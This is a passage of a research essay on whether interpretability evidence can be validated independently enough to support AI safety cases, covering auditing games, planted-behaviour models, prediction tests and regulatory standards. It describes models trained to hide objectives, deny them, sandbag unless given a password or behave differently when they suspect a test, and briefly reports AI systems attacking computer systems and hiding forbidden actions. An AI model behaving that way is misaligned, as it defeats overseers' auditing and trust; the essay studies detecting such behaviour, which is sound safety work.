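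Researchers can tell the circuits apart with a further intervention. If they force *A* to 1, the model outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with only *B* does not include *A*, so it predicts that the output will still equal *X*, which is wrong when *X* = 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the circuit with only *A* in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components.

This worked because the example's formula shows which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and the paper treats finding the interventions that expose it as an open problem. Until that problem is solved, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of surviving explanations ("either pathway suffices") instead of whichever one the algorithm returned. That advice seems to apply to Bayat Makou and colleagues' interchangeable copying circuits.

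### Finding what someone else has hidden

In an auditing game, one team trains a behaviour into a model and another team tries to discover it without being told what it is. The answer comes from the training data, so it exists before anyone chooses an interpretability method. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had trained to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of four teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques available, so the result doesn't isolate what interpretability contributed.

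Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent in *AuditBench*, which let them repeat each audit 16 times with different tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were further trained not to confess to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use at most one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

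| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the model's answer, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by nearly four percentage points.

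In the best case for sparse autoencoders, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs when using them, compared with 1 of 16 when using chat alone. But with each of two of the helper-assisted prompting tools, it detected the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

An audit can fail even when the tool gives good information. On a model that cheated at programming by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of this gap, the audit measures the tool and the agent together, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same features.

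Every AuditBench model also has a hidden behavior, so the main score doesn't measure how often a tool raises a false alarm. The red team in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) prepared five models, only two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompting and probes for deception, the blue team classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and raised false alarms on all three normal ones.

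The probes had correctly flagged one underperforming model, but the distracting habits set them off too. When Taylor and colleagues let the blue team train the models as well, it got two of the five right. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, the distracting habits served as a control for the audit, as null models do for a probe, and exposed a weakness that would have gone unnoticed without them.

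### Planted behaviours may be too easy to read

Auditing games rest on the assumption that a behaviour trained into a model resembles one that arose by itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 33 models with planted behaviours, and the original version of each, on 10,000 passages of random web text unrelated to those behaviours, and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these differences into words, 20% to 80% of the words were relevant to the planted behaviour. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the top words included "culinary".

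An AI agent with this information identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without it did so for 39%, although it could send ten times as many prompts. Minder and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time. Removing the constant signal made the models worse at predicting their special training data, and it made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training left little or no such signal.

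Narrow training creates a constant difference in activity, so it reintroduces circularity when the method being tested looks for such a difference and assumes that behaviours leave one. A high score is then weak evidence that the method works for behaviours that leave no constant difference.

It is unclear how to make planted behaviours more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated training data, and in their tests the agent failed when they added an equal amount of it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found this remedy unreliable. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and tuned the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. They then made eight comparisons using activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activity.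 Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to detect in two comparisons, clearly easier in two, and about as hard as before in the other four.

The training method mattered much more. An auditor using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another quirky model's answers. The rate was only 5.6% when that other model had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that imitation removes the unnatural style of the original training data. Their models had about a billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones, but they show that quirks can be much harder to identify in one model than in another that behaves the same way.

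Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed eleven earlier studies that planted behaviours in models. All had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. In one released set, the models' reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's. They then tested 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activity into word predictions. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61).

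These are correlations, so the damage may not have made the quirks harder to read. Still, the results mean that auditors cannot correct a score simply by lowering it to account for artificiality, because the bias may run in either direction and differ between tools. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the damage and then averaging the trained model's weights with the original's to reduce it. That makes the model more normal overall, but it may still store the planted behaviour differently from a model that acquired the behaviour naturally.

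### Predicting how a model will react

Researchers can avoid planting anything by studying odd behaviour that models already show. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3 explaining a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. One hypothesis was that the parameter names caused the error. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 attempts.

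They automated this procedure to collect many such cases from real user conversations. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

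None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model, whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made them. Karvonen and colleagues also had an AI agent spend a night optimising how the predictor used each tool, but the predictions still did not improve.

They think planted behaviours are easier because the tools reveal a concept that nothing in the conversation would suggest, such as a secret word that never appears in it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor already has, so the missing information is whether that feature caused the behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they stated a causal link only 0.6% of the time.

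The correct answers come from changing a prompt and sampling new responses, which none of the three tools does. The test would be circular for a method that edits prompts, because the method could run the same experiment that defines the correct answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore exclude such methods, along with those that intervene on activations, so their result doesn't apply to circuits found by ablation. Their test also covers only behaviours that a clean edit can switch on or off. They accept that interpretability is most valuable where no such edit exists, as when researchers want to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model. A tool could detect that suspicion and still fail this test. But if a tool doesn't help in cases we can check, we have little reason to trust it in the others.

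### Useful without being faithful

The usual objection to prediction and other practical tests is that a method can pass them without describing the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg's misleading highlighter improved people's decisions with random words. In a real example, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so good predictions didn't require access to the internal state that produced the behaviour.

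The same applies to fixing a problem. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored every underperforming model to full performance, but it did not show why any of them had underperformed.

Faithfulness may not matter to someone who only wants a working tool, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives some support to judging explanations by what they let people predict and control. It does matter once people rely on a tool in situations where nobody has tested it. The highlighter helps only as long as the good-looking words it marks accompany correct answers, and a user has no way to tell when that stops being true.

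A simple baseline is to have the predictor work from the transcript alone. If it does better with the tool, the tool has supplied something useful. That could still be general knowledge from the tool's own training, so a stricter baseline would give the predictor the same kind of tool, trained without activations. Even a simple baseline can be hard to beat, as Chanin shows with examples in which sparse autoencoders do worse than plain logistic regression.

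Baselines also help test claims that a tool suggests good hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of some behaviour, including Claude's unexpected answers in Russian. They report that Claude Opus could guess the cause in every case from a description of the behaviour alone. The faulty training data behind the Russian answers was real, so that explanation is still supported, but the comparison weakens the claim that researchers needed the tool to think of it.

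### Which assumptions each check removes

| Check | What it can refute | Shared assumption it removes | Assumption that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised networks | That the result reflects something the network learned | A score above chance means a learned mechanism | The null model differs from the real one in the relevant way |
| Random circuits | That these components are special | A high faithfulness score is hard to get | Replaced signals don't distort the comparison |
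| Additional interventions | A rival explanation that fitted the earlier data | One good fit means a unique explanation | Researchers know which interventions separate the rivals |
| Planted behaviours | That a method helps to find something unknown | The method's own measurements define the right answer | Planted behaviours resemble natural ones |
| Predicting prompt edits | That a tool reveals what drives a behaviour | Agreement inside the model is enough | An edit to the prompt can isolate the cause |
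| Practical task with a baseline | That a method adds to simpler alternatives | A faithfulness score measures something of value | The benefit comes from a correct account of the model |

Tests on random networks and tests with planted behaviours complement each other particularly well. A tool that passes the randomisation test depends on what the model learned but may describe it wrongly, which an audit can catch. However, lucky guesses can also succeed in an audit. Szablewski and colleagues estimated how often this happens by scoring the output for one quirk as though the model had a different one, and many of their logit lens results scored no better than this baseline. Researchers could go further by secretly giving the auditor tool outputs from a different model. If the success rate stayed the same, the tool would not have contributed to it.

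## Standards for interpretability evidence in a safety case

Safety cases connect test results to decisions about whether to use a system. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and engineers now keep a case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. Circular tests can do harm here because a developer may release a model based on a result that would have looked the same if the interpretability method were wrong.

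### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a framework for building and challenging safety cases. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation or experiment, and an argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, establishes the claim.

Suppose a developer wants to rely on a model's good behaviour in safety tests. The model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test, so part of the case might look like this:

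- **Claim:** The model did not suspect a test.
- **Evidence:** A natural language autoencoder wrote 10,000 descriptions of the model's internal activity during the tests, and none of them mentioned a test.
- **Argument:** If the model had suspected a test, some of the descriptions would have mentioned it.
- **Side claim:** The descriptions report such suspicions when the model has them.

The argument works only if the side claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that the narrower claims guarantee the wider one. Any gap then has to appear in the case as a side claim that needs its own evidence.

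A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a transcript in which the model writes "this looks like a test". An undercutting defeater, such as circular validation, is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the developer supports the side claim with the autoencoder's reconstruction score, a critic can reply that a tool trained on false descriptions scored almost as well as a normal one. The descriptions may still be accurate, but the score gives little reason to think so.

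The developer has to refute each defeater, change the system or the case, or record the defeater as a residual doubt and judge it acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby want a systematic search for defeaters because people building a safety case are trying to support the system, which makes confirmation bias likely.

They also require evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. Their example is a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. Engineers have validated the oracle thoroughly, but on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed a little. The validation would have gone equally well whether or not the oracle handles the new requirements correctly, so its weight is zero. One measure they recommend, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability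 if *c* is false:

weight = (P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

The completeness test, which integrated gradients always passes, also has a weight of zero.

### How much error a passed check leaves

Suppose a method's explanations are wrong 20% of the time, and a check passes 95% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, 800 are right and 760 of those pass. The check's value depends on how many of the 200 wrong explanations also pass.

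| | Independent check | Check that shares the method's assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong explanations that pass | 10%, or 20 | 80%, or 160 |
| All explanations that pass | 780 | 920 |
| Chance that a passing explanation is wrong | 2.6% | 17.4% |
| Weight of a pass | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The circular check lowers the chance of error only from 20% to 17.4%. A second check with the same assumption may add nothing, since it could pass the same explanations. If the developer instead adds the independent check to the circular one, and their errors are unrelated, 722 right explanations and 16 wrong ones pass both. The chance of error falls to 2.2%, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the independent check.

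*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up. It studies a fragment of a case arguing that a model can't give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks. All seven components of the fragment must hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

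If one of the seven claims were an interpretability claim with a 2.6% chance of error, the other six would each need about 99.6% confidence. If it had a 17.4% chance of error, overall confidence couldn't exceed 82.6%, however good the other evidence was. Barrett and colleagues note that a safety case might tolerate weaker components if several diverse arguments supported the same claim.

The percentages in the table are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. To estimate how many wrong explanations pass, a developer could run the check on explanations known to be wrong, such as descriptions of a different model's activity. But the check might reject those more easily than the mistakes the method makes in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgments and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high, although they find it useful to try a range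 of values.

### How developers use interpretability evidence

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 included natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who built them, used them to diagnose unwanted behaviours and to detect the model's unstated suspicions that it was being tested.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further towards such work. The team had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has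 reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Standards are also needed for investigating real incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

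Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving practical problems and measuring progress empirically.

These uses don't all need equally strong evidence. If a tool suggests the cause of an incident and investigators then look for that cause in the training data, a wrong suggestion mainly wastes their time. A monitor that supplements other monitors can be useful even if it misses a lot. The evidence must be much stronger when a developer relies on the absence of alerts, as in the example about suspected tests, because a suspicion that the tool missed would not show up in the evidence. Anthropic's refusal to use these tools as the main defence seems right for that reason.

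### Whether two analysts would file the same explanation

Regulation may create more demand for explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) quotes three provisions of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. People subject to certain automated decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

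None of the quoted passages mentions circuits or specifies a test of faithfulness. Mahale considers mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for the documentation, but a provider could arguably satisfy the wording by describing the system's design. His experiment is therefore about what would happen if providers filed circuits as documentation, which the Act doesn't explicitly require.

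He argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if a second auditor would reach the same conclusion. To test this, he searched for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 many times, varying seven choices:

- seven objectives for discovering the circuit
- seven kinds of ablation
- four ways of corrupting the prompts, for the five kinds of ablation that use corrupted prompts
- four evaluation metrics, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency
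- three thresholds that determine the circuit's size
- two versions of the prompts
- five random samples of prompts

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. A program then turned each circuit into a standard statement about the model. The main version of this statement classifies the behaviour as depending mostly on early, middle or late layers, and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed.

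One discovery objective crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. The threshold rule accepted no circuit in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 produced a statement.

Two of these combinations, picked at random, gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers. An auditor who received both would have contradictory accounts of where the same behaviour arises. The choice of evaluation metric influenced the statements most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when it was fixed. When any other single choice was fixed, at least 70% disagreed.

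Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
| --- | --- |
| All combinations that produced a statement | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Statement leaves out the circuit's size | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, and statement leaves out size | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, compared at the same size | 42.3% |

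The circuits contain some information, since they agree more often than random circuits of the same size. But the 27% figure averages over circuits of very different sizes. About a third had only 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, out of 32,491 in the model. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement, while at each smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. The smallest circuits got only about half of the test examples right, so a careful analyst might have refused to file them.

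Bayat Makou and colleagues' work on interchangeable circuits raises the possibility that different circuits are versions of one mechanism, which would make their disagreement matter less. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits succeeded on the same examples. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. He concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

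This evidence is convincing for the small circuits, though some of them may simply be failing at the task. It is weaker for the largest circuits, which got about 95% of examples right, because kappa then depends on whether they fail on the same few examples. Two versions of one mechanism could easily fail on different ones.

Mahale turns the experiment into a rule for regulators, which he calls filability. For a tolerance α, a claim is fit to file if

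(share of combinations that give the most common statement) ≥ 1 − α

Even a generous tolerance of 20% requires 80% agreement. The IOI circuits reached 41.1%, and the simplest statement tested, which had only two possible outcomes, reached 72.9%. The rule requires a provider to publish its list of defensible settings and the program that turns circuits into statements. Regulators don't have to decide which settings are correct.

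However, the rule only measures whether settings agree, so a wrong explanation can pass if every setting relies on the same false assumption. A claim vague enough to fit any circuit also passes, and a provider could leave out settings it expects to give a different result. The rule therefore gives a strong reason to reject claims that fail it, but only a weak reason to accept those that pass.

The 73.2% figure comes from one small model and one task. The threshold rule rejected 78% of the combinations that used sufficiency but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, so the surviving combinations are unbalanced. Mahale has planned a replication on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model but has not yet run it, and he says nobody has tested whether the conclusion holds at scale.

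### What published proposals ask for

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used incomparable methods. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticism and negative results, from which the field could develop auditing guidelines. Their first examples of such guidelines include running a method on null models, testing explanations on new kinds of input and reporting unfavourable cases.

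Another guideline is to confirm correlations with interventions such as ablation. Ablation is an independent test of a probe but not of a circuit found by ablation, so a guideline has to specify the interpretability method as well as the test.

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) ask whether a method produces the right kind of evidence for self-driving car safety, before considering how good that evidence is. They derived 19 criteria from four publications on vehicle and machine-learning safety. To identify hazards, for instance, engineers need a chain of cause and effect from a triggering condition to dangerous behaviour. SHAP returns a ranked list of features, and even a better ranking would not provide that chain. In one failure caused by a change in brightness, SHAP ranked brightness eighth.

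A structural causal model, which draws causes and effects as a graph, scored 8 out of 8 on hazard identification, while the best non-causal method scored 3. Part of this lead comes from Priyadershi and colleagues' strict technical reading of "causal" in the standards. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

A graph with wrong arrows would also meet all the criteria, because they concern only the type of output. In a trial on 1,996 driving clips, comparing clean clips with altered ones revealed an effect for all seven kinds of alteration, but the fitted graph included a path for only three. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore treat their criteria as necessary but not sufficient.

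Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could be a way to evaluate models if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three conditions. They rate probing as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible.

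Testing an interpretation's predictions on unfamiliar cases is the most effective way to expose circular reasoning. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data include doctors who are all men, and no other men. One neuron determines whether the model uses a masculine word. Researchers could describe it as a neuron for "doctor" or for "male", and both descriptions would hold up however often they repeated the test on similar data. Only an unfamiliar case, such as a man who isn't a doctor, can show which is correct.

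*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations in general, recommends that evaluators report how sensitive their results are to different choices, relate their conclusions to decision criteria chosen in advance, and disclose limitations.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different standard, which judges interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability research. This can be enough for a safety case. If the claim is only that a monitor catches 90% of a certain kind of sabotage attempt, the developer can measure the detection rate on known attempts. But the developer has no known cases for testing a claim about suspicions that a model never expresses, so that claim still depends on faithful explanations.

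### A standard for independent validation

None of these proposals explicitly requires a developer to compare the method's assumptions with the test's. The standard below adds that comparison to requirements from the published work.

| Requirement | Published basis | New element |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. List the assumptions of the method and of each test side by side | Bloomfield and Rushby make side claims explicit; Lan and colleagues track the assumptions behind a claim | The comparison |
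| 2. Include at least one test that could fail if the method's main assumption were false | Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence to separate a claim from its opposite; Lee and colleagues require falsifiable claims | Applying this to the method's main assumption |
| 3. Fix the settings, tests and pass marks beforehand | Mahale fixed his analysis plan; *Evaluation Cards* asks about criteria set in advance | None |
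| 4. Report results for null models and alternative settings | Lan and colleagues; Mahale | Requiring both |
| 5. Use outside testers who don't know the expected answer | Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers | Making the testers blind |
| 6. Limit the claim to what the tests covered | *Evaluation Cards* asks for limitations | Making this a condition of using the evidence |

The example about suspected tests shows how the requirements would work together. The method assumes that if another network can reconstruct the model's activity from a text, the text describes that activity correctly.

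| Possible test | What the test assumes | Could it expose a false main assumption? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction score on new activity | Good reconstruction means a correct description | No |
| Checking descriptions against the prompt | Accuracy about the prompt carries over to the model's beliefs | Partly |
| Models trained to suspect a test when they receive a harmless cue | Planted suspicions resemble natural ones | Yes |

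For the last of these tests, an outside team could train some copies of the model to treat a particular date format as a sign of a test, and train other copies on the same format without that meaning. The team would then give all the copies the same prompts. The interpretability tool should mention a test for the first group but not for the second, which it couldn't do if it only summarised the prompt.

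Before the experiment, the developer and the outside team would agree on what counts as a mention and how many errors to accept. They would run the original model as a control and repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings. The people reading the descriptions wouldn't know which copy had produced each one.

Suppose the tool detects the suspicion in 17 of 20 altered copies. That is good evidence that it can detect such suspicions, but at 95% confidence the true detection rate could be as low as 66%. The original claim that the model "did not suspect a test" would therefore be too strong. The developer could instead say that the tool detects many planted suspicions of this kind in this model, and that it reported none during the safety tests.

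Any explanation of a large model leaves things out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to identify the simplifications in a safety case and show that they are "true enough" for the decision. A one-line description of a model's state may be true enough to start an investigation but not to justify removing another safeguard.

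### Cost

Mahale's experiment took 1,320 searches for circuits in a very small model, which would be impractical for a frontier model. A developer could test a random sample of settings instead. With a sample of 30, the 80% standard would require at least 24 settings to agree on a statement. If the most common statement had only 41.1% support, the chance of that many agreeing on it would be below one in 10,000. Only about half the settings in Mahale's experiment produced a statement, so the developer would need to try about 60 to get 30 that did. A sample of this size would be enough to catch a failure as large as the one he found, but not to settle a close case.

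Higher detection rates take more cases to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a tool catches at least 99% of planted suspicions, the developer would need about 300 separate cases with no misses. Using many prompts with one altered model would take less work, but the cases would not be independent, because an unusual feature of that model could affect them all.

The effort spent resolving a doubt about an interpretability result should depend on how much the safety case relies on that result. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest deciding which defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) to tackle first by how much each could affect the case, how likely it is to be justified and how much work it would take to resolve. A doubt about a tool that only suggests leads would rank low, while a doubt about the only evidence for a critical claim would rank near the top. If the developer couldn't do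 the work needed to resolve that second doubt, the claim shouldn't be in the case.

Outside testing also requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies may be reluctant to give. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently provide safety cases to customers who want to build on their models. Those customers therefore can't check whether the interpretability tests in a safety case share the assumptions of the methods they validate.

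### Whether independence is possible

Validation cannot be fully independent, because every test rests on some assumption that takes another test to check. A partly independent test can still reduce error. In the earlier calculation, 760 right explanations and 160 wrong ones passed the circular check, so 17.4% of those that passed were wrong. If a second test passes 95% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, that share falls to 10.0%. A third test of the same quality lowers it to 5.5%, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to those of the second. Tests that all use planted behaviours might share a weakness, so it would be better to combine different kinds of test.

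A more serious worry is that a standard could make weak evidence look credible. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) considers the objection that standardised evidence about a model's internals could repeat existing weaknesses under "a veneer of causal explanation". For example, a probe could give the same result every time without measuring anything relevant to safety. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

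Developers could also learn to pass the tests, as Hsia and colleagues did with their wrapper. A developer that knew every cue in advance could tune its tool to those cues, so outside testers would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

A standard also has to cover cases where the evidence isn't good enough. *Behavioural Assurance* argues that if mechanistic evidence can't reach the required level of reproducibility, regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to support instead of accepting a weaker substitute. In the example, the developer could drop the claim about what the model suspected and restrict what the model can do, so that the risk stays limited even if the model behaved well only because it was being tested. The safety case would then need evidence that the restrictions will hold, but it wouldn't depend on reading the model's internal state.
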